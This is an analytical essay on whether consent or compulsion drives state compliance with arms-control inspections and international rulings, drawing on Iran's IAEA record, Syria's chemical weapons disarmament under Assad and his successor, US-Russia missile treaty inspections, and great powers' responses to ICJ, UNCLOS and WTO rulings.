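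Governments also differ from volunteers because the people who agree to a rule are often not the people who later have to obey it. Warren and co-authors found that when a country's executive moved to the left or right, the government's likelihood of complying with Article VIII changed. A player in an experiment votes on a rule and obeys it within the same hour, but a safeguards agreement may last for decades, under leaders who had no part in negotiating it. Officials' habits may keep a state compliant through such changes, as the Chayeses expected, but that compliance comes more from routine than from consent.

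The effect of consent that seems most likely to carry over is that it gives governments information about each other. When a rival ratifies an equal ban, opens its own plants and accepts political damage at home, other governments learn something about its intentions. They may then comply because they expect the rival to comply, even if they don't feel morally bound by their own signatures. This could work between two states that each fear the other will arm, provided that ratifying is burdensome enough to deter a state that plans to cheat. It would have done little to make Iraq comply, because the inspections applied to Iraq alone and its cooperation did not depend on whether anyone else disarmed.

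## What happened when the Security Council added compulsion to treaty inspection in Iran and Syria?

States that chose inspection are hard to compare with states that had it forced on them, because the two groups differ in so many other ways. For Iran and Syria, we can instead compare the same state before and after the Security Council added compulsion. Both had joined treaties that required them to admit inspectors from the IAEA or the OPCW, and the Council then ordered them to cooperate with those same inspectors. In Iraq, by contrast, the Council had set up a new inspectorate. Comparing each state over time reduces the problem of differences between states but does not remove it, since threats, rewards and even governments also changed.

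### Iran stays out of the Council, 2003–2006

Iran joined the NPT in 1970 but hid uranium enrichment work from the IAEA for about 18 years, until an exile group exposed two sites in 2002. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, and the centrifuges that do it can make either reactor fuel or bomb material. In September 2003, five months after American troops captured Baghdad, the IAEA's Board gave Iran until the end of October to disclose everything. A referral to the Security Council was the obvious next step.

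Ten days before the deadline, Iran promised Britain, France and Germany that it would suspend enrichment and accept an Additional Protocol. It signed the protocol in December and acted as though it were in force, although the Iranian parliament never ratified it. Inspectors could now visit centrifuge workshops that an ordinary safeguards agreement would not have let them enter, and in 2005 Iran twice let them into buildings at the Parchin military complex. Iran was not legally required to give this access, and seems to have done so mainly to keep its case out of the Security Council. It also went on concealing part of its past work.

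The arrangement began to fail in August 2005, when Iran rejected a European offer and restarted a plant at Isfahan that prepares uranium for enrichment. That autumn its parliament passed a law requiring the government to stop all voluntary measures if the Board referred the country. The Board did so on 4 February 2006, and within days Iran stopped applying the protocol.

### Under orders, 2006–2015

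According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), the Council first told Iran to halt certain nuclear activities and cooperate with the IAEA, then imposed sanctions when Iran refused. In Resolution 1737 of December 2006, the Council also ordered Iran to give inspectors whatever access they needed to verify that it had halted those activities and to settle their open questions. The Council imposed three more rounds of sanctions by June 2010.

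Iran replied that the NPT gave it a right to enrich and that the Council should not be handling a matter that belonged to the IAEA. In January 2007 it barred 38 inspectors. In March, after the second round of sanctions, it stopped telling the IAEA about new nuclear plants at the design stage and went back to an older rule that required it to report a plant only six months before nuclear material arrived. In September 2009 the American, British and French leaders revealed that Iran was building an enrichment plant inside a mountain at Fordow. Iran had told the IAEA about the plant only a few days before, probably because it had learned that others knew.

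Iran did not suspend enrichment, which was the Council's main demand. It instead increased its centrifuges from 164 in 2006 to about 19,000 by late 2013, though not all of them were running.

Yet inspectors kept visiting Iran's declared plants throughout these years. They took samples, checked seals and reported every three months how much uranium Iran had enriched. Iran withdrew the access it considered voluntary but kept up most of what its safeguards agreement required. These ordinary inspections suggest that Council orders made little difference to Iran's cooperation, although the protocol alone would suggest that compulsion had ended it.

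### The 2015 nuclear deal

Two things changed before Iran made a deal. American and European sanctions cut its oil exports by about half from 2012, and the United States accepted that Iran could keep some enrichment, which it had previously refused. These changes came so close together that we cannot easily say which mattered more.

In July 2015 Iran reached the agreement with the five permanent members of the Council, Germany and the European Union. Iran would cut its installed centrifuges by about two-thirds and, for 15 years, hold no more than 300 kilograms of uranium enriched to 3.67%. (Weapons material is usually around 90%.) It would apply the Additional Protocol again. Inspectors would monitor its centrifuge workshops for 20 years and its supply of uranium ore for 25, monitoring that no other country had accepted. If Iran resisted a visit to an undeclared place, a commission of the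 parties could order access by majority vote, and the process could take no more than 24 days.

The authority behind these inspections was mixed. The text of the deal calls Iran's steps voluntary, and no parliament ratified the deal as a treaty, but the Council endorsed it in Resolution 2231. The widest access that Iran ever gave rested on specific consent, which the Council obtained by lifting its earlier sanctions.

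The deal also reversed the usual effect of the veto. If one of the parties complained of a serious breach, sanctions would return unless the Council voted within 30 days to keep them lifted. One veto would therefore be enough to restore sanctions, and Russia could not use its own to protect Iran. Diplomats called this "snapback". A single permanent member had been able to keep sanctions on Iraq, and under this clause one could restore them on Iran almost as easily.

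### From the American withdrawal to the strikes

President Donald Trump took the United States out of the deal in May 2018 and restored American sanctions, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. Iran kept to them for another year. From the middle of 2019 it broke one limit after another, but it let inspectors watch and measure what it was doing. However, it delayed visits to two undeclared sites for about seven months in 2020, while the IAEA was asking about past nuclear work there.

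In November 2020 an attack that Iran blamed on Israel killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, the scientist who had led Iran's early weapons research. Within days, parliament passed a law requiring the government to end the extra inspections unless Iran got relief from oil and banking sanctions. Iran got no relief, and on 23 February 2021 it stopped applying the protocol for the second time.

The loss was serious because inspectors depend on "continuity of knowledge", an unbroken record from cameras, seals and visits showing where material and equipment have gone. Crisis Group quotes a report that September by Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director-general, that the Agency's confidence in maintaining this record had "significantly further declined". He added that Iran had still not resolved questions about four undeclared locations after about two years. In June 2022, after the Board criticised it over those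 locations, Iran removed 27 of the Agency's cameras.

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA Board found Iran in non-compliance, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*. Israel attacked the next day, and on 22 June the United States struck the enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz and the complex at Isfahan. Iran then passed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA until it had guarantees for the safety of its plants and scientists. Safeguards agreements have no clause permitting this, and the Agency insists in a later report that Iran cannot suspend its agreement "under any circumstances", as quoted in The Algemeiner's *First IAEA Report on Iran’s Nuclear Program Since February Shows Little Change*.

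### Sanctions return, and then war

Britain, France and Germany started the snapback procedure on 28 August 2025, while offering to delay it if Iran readmitted inspectors and resumed talks. Twelve days later Grossi and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, signed an agreement in Cairo on how inspections would restart. World Nuclear News' *Iran, IAEA agree to resume cooperation* reports that Grossi called the agreement an important step. The Europeans did not think the agreement was enough, and the UN sanctions returned at the end of September.

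On 20 October Ali Larijani, the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, said Iran had cancelled the Cairo agreement. JNS quotes him recalling that Araghchi had warned this would happen if the sanctions came back. But the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* notes that Iran had taken no steps to carry out the agreement by 12 November. It is therefore hard to know how much the sanctions reduced access.

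The IAEA's last estimate, for 13 June 2025, was that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60%. Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections* reports that, by the Agency's yardstick, this would be enough for ten weapons if Iran enriched it further. The Agency was still asking to see the material when the United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026 and hit nuclear sites again.

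In June the United States and Iran signed a 14-point memorandum on ending the war, and Grossi expected inspections to resume (Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections*, 2026). Iran insisted that key sites would stay closed until a final deal (The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA says US-Iran deal gives inspectors access to Iran*). Over the next three months it opened no sites to inspectors, not even undamaged plants, according to a UK government statement (2026) citing the Agency's September report.

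The Board referred Iran to the Council on 9 September 2026, for the first time in twenty years. The vote was 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions. Russia and China voted against and joined Iran in a statement that the decision had no legal basis, so further action by the Council is unlikely. Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, said Iran was willing to accept verification, but only within a diplomatic agreement.

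In November Grossi could report recent inspections only at the Bushehr power reactor, which the attacks had not damaged. The United States and three European governments accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, replied that blaming Iran reversed cause and effect, according to the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV (*Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*, 2026). On 7 December the head of Iran's nuclear organisation, Mohammad Eslami, said that the IAEA had no inspectors in the country and that Iran's Leader had not authorised talks (Press TV, *IAEA has no inspectors in Iran; Leader has not authorized talks*, 2026).

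### Did compulsion destroy Iran's cooperation?

The table sets Iran's access against the legal position at the time.

| Period | Legal position | Access that Iran gave |
|---|---|---|
| December 2003 – February 2006 | Voluntary use of the Additional Protocol, under threat of referral | Declared plants and many other places |
| February 2006 – 2013 | Council orders, with UN sanctions from December 2006 | Declared plants |
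| January 2016 – May 2018 | The nuclear deal, with UN sanctions lifted | The widest access so far |
| May 2018 – February 2021 | The deal without the United States; American sanctions back | Nearly the same, with delays at two places |
| February 2021 – June 2025 | UN sanctions still lifted | Declared plants, with less and less monitoring |
| June – September 2025 | After the strikes, before UN sanctions returned | None at bombed sites, very little elsewhere |
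| September 2025 – November 2026 | UN sanctions restored; war from February | None at bombed sites, occasional visits elsewhere |

Two events fit the claim that compulsion destroyed cooperation. Iran dropped the Additional Protocol right after the 2006 referral and cancelled the Cairo agreement after the UN sanctions returned. Both times, it had announced beforehand what it would withdraw and why, which looks more like bargaining than injured pride.

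The *threat* of compulsion had also helped to produce the concessions that Iran later withdrew. Iran accepted the protocol in 2003 to avoid a referral and signed in Cairo in 2025 to avoid snapback. Once the Board and the Europeans had carried out their threats, Iran had much less to gain by cooperating. These are only two cases, and in 2003 Iranian leaders were probably also thinking of the invasion of Iraq. Still, they suggest that the threat of Council action can secure access while a state hopes to avoid that action, and that once the Council acts, it has little left to offer unless it also sets credible terms for ending the pressure.

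UN compulsion cannot explain Iran's cuts to inspection in 2021, because the UN sanctions were not in force. The American withdrawal explains them much better, since the Iranian law was aimed at the sanctions Trump had restored. The delay of almost three years weakens this explanation only slightly, because Iran first hoped that Europe would make up for its losses, and later that a new American president would rejoin the deal. Hurd's self-interested state would behave this way when its reward ends.

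The sharpest fall in access came with the attacks of June 2025. The attacks are a far more likely cause than the Board's finding of non-compliance, which came only a day earlier. Iran first responded to that finding by announcing another enrichment plant, and it shut the inspectors out only after the bombing. It had also kept its declared plants open to inspectors during nine years of Council resolutions.

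In a statement to IAEA members in November 2026, Iran also argued that inspection data could reach the United States, which sits on the Board, and help it plan attacks. It pointed to an American offer of up to $20 million for information about its nuclear programme (EconoTimes' *U.S. and European Powers Press Iran to Restore IAEA Site Access* (2026)). Iran has an obvious interest in saying this, but the worry is reasonable. The transparency-security trade-off is nearly complete here, because inspectors trying to verify compliance most need to know where the 440.9 kilograms of uranium are, and anyone planning to destroy the uranium would need the same information.

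The argument is weaker for the wrecked enrichment halls, whose locations are publicly known. Grossi has said that no technical reason prevents visits to the damaged plants. Iran could reply that an inspector's description of the damage would help the United States decide whether to bomb again, but it has not offered even a limited visit that might test this.

Western governments tend to prefer concealment as the explanation. Iran did hide Fordow, and it never satisfied the IAEA about the undeclared locations. But it also hid things while it was cooperating, so a wish to conceal does not explain why access rose in 2016 and collapsed in 2025. It may explain which questions Iran always refused to answer. Since the strikes, that motive has been almost impossible to distinguish from fear, because Iran would refuse to say where its uranium is whether it was protecting it from bombs or saving it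 for a weapon.

On balance, inspectors seem to have lost some voluntary access because of the Council's compulsion, while the American withdrawal removed Iran's main reason for giving it. Because of the attacks, they also lost access that Iran was legally bound to give. The new referral has changed little so far. The Council's orders are unlikely to influence Iran much while Russia and China, two permanent members, deny that the old resolutions are back in force.

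### Syria joins a treaty to avoid an attack

On 21 August 2013 rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, on the edge of Damascus. The United States prepared to bomb Syria. Russia, Syria's ally, proposed that Syria give up its chemical weapons instead. Syria acceded to the Chemical Weapons Convention on 14 September. Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026) says it did so under Russian and American pressure and to avert air strikes.

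The treaty alone would have given Syria a fairly ordinary timetable and let it declare its own sites. On 27 September the OPCW's Executive Council set stricter terms. Syria had to give up its entire chemical weapons programme by the middle of 2014, and inspectors could visit any site that another member linked to the programme, without using the challenge procedure, which no member has ever used.

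Hours later the Security Council adopted Resolution 2118 unanimously. It made the OPCW's decision binding on Syria as a UN member and ordered it to give inspectors unfettered access to all sites and to the people they wanted to question. If Syria failed to comply, the Council would impose measures under Chapter VII, but these needed another vote, which Russia could veto.

Syria became subject to a treaty, a decision of the treaty's executive body and a Security Council order almost at once, and it is doubtful that it really consented to any of them. Syria had a better case than Iraq for invoking the Vienna Convention's rule against treaties obtained by unlawful force, since nobody had authorised the threatened American strikes. But it never made the argument. Escaping from the Chemical Weapons Convention would have revived the threat, and the Council's order would have bound Syria anyway.

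Syria's accession is therefore about as close to imposed as a treaty commitment can be. If specific consent leads to steadier cooperation because a government has really chosen the rules, we should not expect much of that effect in Syria.

### What Syria gave up and what it kept

Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals and 27 production facilities. Ahmet Üzümcü, who then led the OPCW, wanted his organisation to run the operation with UN support, while the UN wanted to run it with OPCW support. According to Uzumcu (2024), the UN Secretary-General proposed that they run it jointly, and Üzümcü agreed. More than thirty countries and the European Union paid into the operation's trust fund.

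The last declared chemicals left Syria in June 2014, during a civil war. The OPCW later verified that other countries had destroyed them and that Syria had destroyed all 27 facilities. Whatever its motives, the Syrian government had surrendered a large and usable arsenal within nine months.

Syria had not surrendered everything. The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) reports that inspectors had found 26 problems in Syria's declaration since 2014 and that only seven had been resolved. The rest involved possibly large quantities of undeclared agents and munitions. Beyond the 26 declared locations, the OPCW has information about more than 100 others that may have been involved in the programme. Syrian forces also kept using chemical weapons, mostly chlorine dropped from helicopters, and used sarin again in 2017.

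President Bashar al-Assad gave up a great deal while he was under pressure, then stopped. The threat of bombing was strongest in 2013, and Russia had staked its credibility on removing the declared stock, which foreign intelligence services largely knew about. Both pressures eased once the chemicals had gone. In February 2017 Russia and China vetoed sanctions over chemical attacks, the measures that the Council had promised in Resolution 2118. American missiles struck Syria in April 2017 and again a year later, but in response to particular attacks, and Syria's declaration did not become more complete afterwards.

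The OPCW could do even less. In July 2020 its Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare what it had hidden, and Syria completed none of the required measures. In April 2021 the members suspended Syria's voting rights, a penalty they had never used before, according to Newsday. Assad's government still did not comply.

### The same orders, a different government

Rebels overthrew Assad on 8 December 2024. The Convention, the OPCW's decision and Resolution 2118 all stayed in force, as the OPCW and several governments soon pointed out. Syria is unusually informative because its government changed while the legal authority stayed the same.

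Syria cooperated much more with inspectors under its new president, Ahmed al-Sharaa. He received the OPCW's director-general in Damascus in February 2025, and by October the organisation had a continuous presence there. Interviews with former weapons experts supported its old suspicion that Assad had not declared the whole programme (OPCW's *Progress in the Implementation of Decision C-SS-4/DEC.3* (2026)). Between March 2025 and May 2026, inspectors visited more than 20 locations and collected 19 samples. The authorities handed over 37 boxes of documents.

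The searches uncovered 42 undeclared aerial bombs in May 2026. Syria added them to its declaration and destroyed them in August, the first destruction of declared weapons in Syria that the OPCW had verified since 2014. Inspectors found suspected production equipment in early November (Ibrahim, 2026, *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*). Later that month, Syria announced that it had destroyed a first chemical missile under OPCW verification (Shatta, 2026, *La Syrie démantèle l’héritage des armes chimiques*). Both accounts come from the Syrian state news agency, though the first reports a speech by the OPCW's director-general.

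The cooperation was not perfect. In January 2026 inspectors learned that 75 undeclared cylinders had vanished from a site near Aleppo, and the army opened an investigation. War in the region drove the OPCW's staff out of the country for several weeks in the spring. Unlike Assad's evasions, these look like the problems of a weak state in a dangerous place, the kind the Chayeses had in mind.

Syria's new government inherited both the treaty and the Security Council's orders without having consented to either, so consent does not explain its behaviour. It had other strong reasons to be open. The weapons were Assad's crime, and every bomb the government uncovered added to the case against him. It also wanted recognition and relief from sanctions. South Africa's government had opened its nuclear files for rather similar reasons.

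The OPCW's members also rewarded Syria early. Under their 2021 decision, Syria would regain its vote only after completing all the measures set in 2020, and as of May 2026 it had completed none. But in November 2025 the members had let the Executive Council take progress into account, and on 9 July 2026 the Council restored Syria's rights by consensus, with 67 co-sponsors (DW). Syria regained its vote after reporting hidden bombs that May, whereas Iraq had found that each new admission made its position worse.

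### Two bodies that named the attackers

Inspectors at first reported only whether chemical weapons had been used in Syria, not who had used them. In August 2015, the Security Council unanimously created the Joint Investigative Mechanism, a team from the UN and the OPCW, to identify those responsible. After a veto caused it to lapse, OPCW members set up their own Investigation and Identification Team. The OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General to the Conference of the States Parties* (2025) describes this sequence, but refers to the veto only as "disagreements".

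| | Joint Investigative Mechanism | Investigation and Identification Team |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Security Council, unanimous, August 2015 | OPCW members, 82 votes to 24, June 2018 |
| Term | One year, then one more | No fixed end |
| Syria's duty to cooperate | A binding Council order | A treaty duty, which the team cannot enforce |
| Attacks it blamed on the government | Four | Six by January 2026 |
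| Attacks it blamed on Islamic State | Two | One |
| Access to Syria under Assad | Some visits | None |
| Outcome | Ended in November 2017 | Still at work in 2026 |

The Mechanism had the stronger legal authority, but the Council had to keep renewing it. In October 2017 it concluded that the Syrian government had used sarin at Khan Shaykhun that April. Russia had accepted the Mechanism's power to assign blame, but when it repeatedly blamed Russia's Syrian ally, Russia rejected its methods and ended it by vetoing its renewal three times in less than a month.

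In 2018, 65 states asked for a special session of the OPCW's members, where no government has a veto. Supporters of letting the OPCW assign blame needed two-thirds of the votes cast and got more than three-quarters. Russia and Syria argued that the Convention gave the OPCW no such power and that the members were taking over the Security Council's job. The objection had some basis, because although Syria had consented to a treaty whose members decide some matters by vote, it had not agreed to this investigation and had voted against it. A government that loses a vote under a treaty can see the decision as much like an imposed one.

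Even the majority supported giving the team power to name attackers only in Syria. The director-general recalled in 2025 that extending this power to every member state was "out of the question" at that session. Governments were apparently more willing to create such a power over another state than to accept it themselves.

Assad did not fully cooperate with either body. His government received the Mechanism's leaders in Damascus and in October 2017 let investigators visit the Shayrat air base, where the United States said the Khan Shaykhun attack had been launched. The government may have hoped to influence a body that Russia had helped create. It refused to let the later team into the country, according to the Syrian human rights group SNHR (2026), and called one of the team's findings "fabricated" (Asharq Al-Awsat's *Syria Rejects OPCW Report It Used Chemical Weapons in 2018*).

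The team worked from outside instead. For its fifth report, the OPCW (2026) collected 53 witness statements, laboratory results for 13 samples and more than 15,600 files, many of them from other governments. It concluded that there were reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped a chlorine cylinder on caves near a hospital at Kafr Zeita in October 2016, injuring 35 people whom it could name. Part of the investigation took place after Assad's fall, when Syria gave the team full access and official documents for the first time. The team had outlasted the Mechanism because no single state could end it. It had no more power to compel Syria than before, but the new government was glad to see the previous one blamed and gave access willingly.

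## How have the great powers treated inspections and rulings that bind them?

Iraq, Iran and Syria were all much weaker than the governments that wanted them inspected. By contrast, each of the five permanent members of the Security Council can veto any order to inspect it, so none has ever had inspectors imposed on it, and no other country could easily bomb or blockade one of them into opening its plants. They have agreed, in some form, to every inspection they admit. If consent alone made governments obey, these five should have a good record, since little else compels them.

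### The exceptions they kept

When the United States ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, it gave up the right to refuse a challenge inspection. But under the U.S. *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998*, the president "may deny a request to inspect any facility in the United States" after finding that the inspection may threaten national security interests.

The same law stops inspectors from sending samples taken in the United States to a laboratory abroad. The OPCW normally has laboratories in different countries analyse the same sample, so that no single government's chemists decide the result, but only American laboratories could analyse samples from an American plant.

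A domestic law does not excuse a state from a treaty, so a president who refused a challenge inspection would still break the Convention. No president is known to have used the power, and presidents have had little occasion to use it because no member has ever requested a challenge inspection. But any government with something to hide could copy the American wording, and the United States would be in a poor position to object.

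The nuclear exceptions are older and began with the negotiations for the NPT. By late 1967 the talks had stalled, partly because industrial countries such as West Germany did not want inspections that their American competitors would escape. President Lyndon Johnson offered to let the IAEA inspect every nuclear activity in the United States except those with "direct national security significance". Britain made a similar offer, and France, the Soviet Union and China reached agreements with the IAEA in the 1980s.

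The IAEA chooses which of the offered plants to inspect. In China it has inspected a power reactor at Qinshan, a small research reactor near Beijing and an enrichment plant that Russia supplied. In Russia it has mostly monitored a reserve of low-enriched uranium at Angarsk, in Siberia.

All five also have Additional Protocols. The United States accepted the full model protocol but added a national security exclusion. In its findings in *22 USC 8101*, Congress calls the American protocol "completely voluntary" and says that the country will neither declare nor open anything of direct national security significance. *National security exclusion*, an American defence procurement rule, adds that the United States may decide on these exclusions "unilaterally". China's and Russia's protocols are much narrower. They mainly require reports on nuclear trade and joint work with countries that have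 no nuclear weapons, which helps the IAEA catch cheating in those countries but does little to open China or Russia to inspection.

These exceptions have some practical justification, because paying inspectors to monitor civilian uranium achieves little in a country that may legally build bombs. Even so, the five states kept the right to decide the limits of their consent.

### Counting each other's missiles

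The strongest evidence that a great power will accept intrusive inspection comes from treaties between Washington and Moscow that let each side inspect the other. The INF Treaty of 1987 abolished their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Inspectors first had 90 days to check every declared facility, 133 in the Soviet Union and 31 in the United States. They then watched the destruction of 2,692 missiles. Each side could also make short-notice visits, 20 a year at first and 10 a year by the end, and keep up to 30 inspectors at one of the other's missile plants. The American inspectors were stationed at Votkinsk, near the Urals, and the Soviet inspectors at Magna, in Utah.

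Inspections under the INF Treaty ended in May 2001, as the treaty had scheduled. By then the Americans had made 851 and the Soviet side 540, according to *State Department on 1987 INF Missile Treaty* (2001). The treaty allowed each side only 185 short-notice inspections in total, so most American visits were to check the original declarations, watch missiles being destroyed or confirm that a site had closed. The two sides sometimes quarreled. In March 1990 the Soviets shipped several missiles out of Votkinsk without letting the Americans use a new X-ray machine on them, and the two governments then negotiated how to operate it. When the inspections ended, Russia's foreign ministry called the experience "unprecedented" and valuable, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *INF Treaty Inspection Regime Successfully Concluded* (2001).

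The ban itself had no end date, but it fared worse without inspectors. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. Russia denied it and complained about American launchers in Romania. Neither government could still inspect the other under the treaty, though the old inspections covered only listed sites and might well have missed the missile. President Trump took the United States out of the treaty in August 2019. Russia promised not to deploy such missiles first, but dropped that promise in August 2025.

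New START, which took effect in 2011, limited each side to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads. Satellites can count silos and submarines, but not the warheads on top of a missile. According to the U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025), when inspectors reached a base, the hosts declared how many warheads each deployed missile there carried. The inspectors then chose one missile and counted its warheads themselves. The hosts could cover the warheads, so inspectors learned the number but very little about the design. This handled the trade-off between transparency and security well, since an enemy gains little from knowing that a particular missile carries three warheads.

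Under New START, each side could make ten inspections of this kind a year and eight of another kind, mostly of weapons in storage or out of service. The State Department's *New START Treaty Implementation Update* of May 2012 reports that both sides used all 18 in 2011. The American official Rose Gottemoeller told reporters, including Air & Space Forces Magazine, that if the Russians announced an inspection, the Americans would announce their own about a day later. The Federation of American Scientists' *A Decade After Signing, New START Treaty Is Working* reports that the two sides had by then carried out 328 inspections and exchanged 19,852 notifications. The maximum for nine full years was 324 inspections, so both sides must have used nearly all their visits.

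During those nine years, each government let inspectors into its missile bases because it wanted to see the other's. No outside power was threatening either of them.

### Why the visits stopped

The total number of New START inspections never rose above 328. The United States and Russia suspended inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and they were still discussing how to restart them when Russia invaded Ukraine. In August 2022 Russia barred inspectors from its sites. *U.S. Conditions Talks on New START Inspections* (Bugos, 2022) reports Russia's explanation that Western sanctions made it hard for its inspectors and aircrews to get visas and other papers. The United States replied that its sanctions did not prevent Russian inspections.

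The two governments could probably have settled a dispute over visas alone. But in February 2023 President Vladimir Putin suspended the treaty, citing a broader reason, Western support for Ukraine. He complained that the West had helped Ukraine attack Russian bomber bases with drones and now wanted to inspect the same bases. His account of Western help was self-serving, but Ukraine had struck one such base twice in December 2022, and a government at war would understandably dislike having American officers visit it.

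The United States responded in kind. It stopped sending Russia updated data in March 2023 and most notifications in June, and The Washington Times (2023) reports that it revoked the visas of Russian inspectors. The tit-for-tat that had kept the inspections going for nine years now helped to dismantle the rest of the system. Russia was also giving up its inspections of American bases, so it must have decided that they were worth less than keeping Americans out of Russian bases.

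Yet Russia seems to have kept roughly to New START's limits after suspending its participation. It said it would, and the State Department had "high confidence" that Russia did not exceed them on a large scale in 2024, though it may have gone slightly over the warhead limit. The Department could not be sure because it had no inspectors there. The treaty had no clause allowing suspension, but it let either side withdraw on three months' notice. That Russia did not withdraw suggests that it still wanted the limits and objected mainly to the inspections.

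New START expired on 5 February 2026. In September 2025, Putin had offered to keep to its central limits for another year, though the Congressional Research Service notes that the offer included no verification. Trump said the idea sounded good, but his government never formally answered (Liang 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*). Trump said he wanted a better treaty, and his officials wanted China in the talks. China refused, saying that the two largest arsenals should shrink first. Russia's foreign minister said his country would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did, but Christopher Yeaw, a senior State Department official, said he knew of no informal agreement to do so (RFE/RL, *New START*).

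Little had changed by the end of the year. In August a source told Kommersant that Russia saw no point in making new proposals (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026). In September the Kremlin's spokesman said US-Russia arms control talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, 2026). Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in November and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but announced no arms control talks (Reuters, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026).

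### Three judgments refused

The United States gave general consent to the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice in 1946. In April 1984, when it learned that Nicaragua was about to sue it over the mining of Nicaraguan harbours, it tried to exclude Central American cases. The Court held that this required six months' notice, which the United States had promised in 1946. The United States then stopped taking part in the case, and in October 1985 it withdrew its general consent.

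In June 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had broken international law by mining Nicaragua's harbours and by arming and training the Contra rebels, and that it owed Nicaragua reparations. Under Article 94 of the UN Charter, a state that wins a case can ask the Security Council to enforce the judgment. The United States paid nothing, and when Nicaragua went to the Council that October, it vetoed a resolution calling for full compliance. A new Nicaraguan government, which wanted American aid, dropped the case in 1991.

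China ratified the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea in 1996. Members accept compulsory settlement of most disputes when they join, but they may exclude some subjects, and in 2006 China excluded sea boundaries and military activities. The Philippines began arbitration in 2013 and worded its claims to avoid those exclusions. In July 2016 the tribunal ruled that China had no legal basis for claiming historic rights to resources across most of the South China Sea. China refused to take part and called the award null and void. It kept the military bases it had built on reefs there, and its coastguard still drives off Philippine boats. China's objection that its exclusions covered the dispute was at least arguable, since a ruling on who owns the resources comes close to drawing a boundary. But the convention lets a tribunal decide its own jurisdiction, and China accepted that rule when it ratified.

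The stakes were much lower for Russia in the *Arctic Sunrise* case, and it partly complied while taking care not to appear to obey. In September 2013 Russian forces seized the Greenpeace ship and its crew of 30 after activists tried to climb an oil platform. The Netherlands, where the ship was registered, brought a case under the same convention. Russia refused to take part, saying that it had excluded disputes about law enforcement. When an international court ordered it to free the ship and crew on payment of a bond, it ignored the deadline. But within weeks an amnesty freed the crew, and Russia released the ship in 2014. A tribunal later awarded the Netherlands about €5.4 million. In 2019 Russia paid €2.7 million, about half that amount, in what both governments called a full and final settlement, but it did not accept the award.

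Britain is now the only permanent member of the UN Security Council that accepts the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction in advance, with some exceptions. After the Marshall Islands sued Britain over nuclear disarmament, Britain excluded cases about nuclear weapons unless the other four nuclear-weapon states also agreed to take part.

### Trade rulings they carried out

The same governments have obeyed World Trade Organization rulings much more often. In March 2002 President George W. Bush put tariffs of up to 30% on imported steel. The WTO's Appellate Body ruled against them in November 2003. The European Union was ready to put its own tariffs on about $2.2 billion of American exports, including oranges from Florida, an important state in the presidential election a year later. Bush lifted the steel tariffs within a month of the ruling.

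China lost a case in 2014 over its limits on exporting rare earths, metals needed for magnets and electronics. It scrapped the quotas in January 2015 and the export taxes that May, meeting the deadline.

Neither concession was very painful. WTO rulings only require a government to change its policy in future, so Bush's steel tariffs had protected the industry for 21 months without penalty, and rare earth prices had collapsed long before China removed its quotas. China restricted rare earth exports again in 2025, this time citing national security, and used the new controls as leverage in its trade dispute with the United States.

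The United States has changed course more openly. In 2018 it again put tariffs on steel, saying its national security required them. WTO panels rejected this argument in December 2022. The United States replied that the WTO had no authority to judge its security, and kept the tariffs. It also appealed to the Appellate Body, which could not hear the case because the United States had been blocking new appointments to it for years.

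### What the obeyed rulings had in common

The table compares these cases with two others involving the United States. In one, the United States and Canada jointly asked the International Court to draw their sea boundary in the Gulf of Maine. In the other, Antigua and Barbuda brought a WTO case against American restrictions on online gambling.

| Ruling | Consent | What obeying would cost | Could the winner retaliate? | Result |
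|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gulf of Maine, 1984 (US) | Specific | Some rich fishing grounds | To some extent | Obeyed |
| Nicaragua, 1986 (US) | General | A war policy the president cared about | No | Refused |
| Steel tariffs, 2003 (US) | General | Protection for one industry | Yes | Obeyed |
| Online gambling, 2005 (US) | General | Little | Barely | Never settled with Antigua |
| Rare earths, 2014 (China) | General | Some control over exports | Yes | Obeyed |
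| *Arctic Sunrise*, 2015 and 2017 (Russia) | General | A small sum and some pride | Barely | Half paid |
| South China Sea, 2016 (China) | General | Claims to most of a sea | No | Refused |
| Steel tariffs, 2022 (US) | General | Freedom to invoke national security | Yes | Refused |

Great powers that gave general consent have sometimes complied and sometimes refused, so general consent predicts very little. Specific consent looks like a better predictor. The International Court drew the Gulf of Maine boundary in October 1984, and the United States accepted it while contesting the same Court's right to hear Nicaragua's case. But the selection effect applies here too, because a government that agrees to send a particular dispute to judges has usually decided that it could accept losing. Specific consent can also fail. Russia had agreed to New START's inspection rules, down to the number of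 visits, but it stopped the visits when its relations with the United States collapsed.

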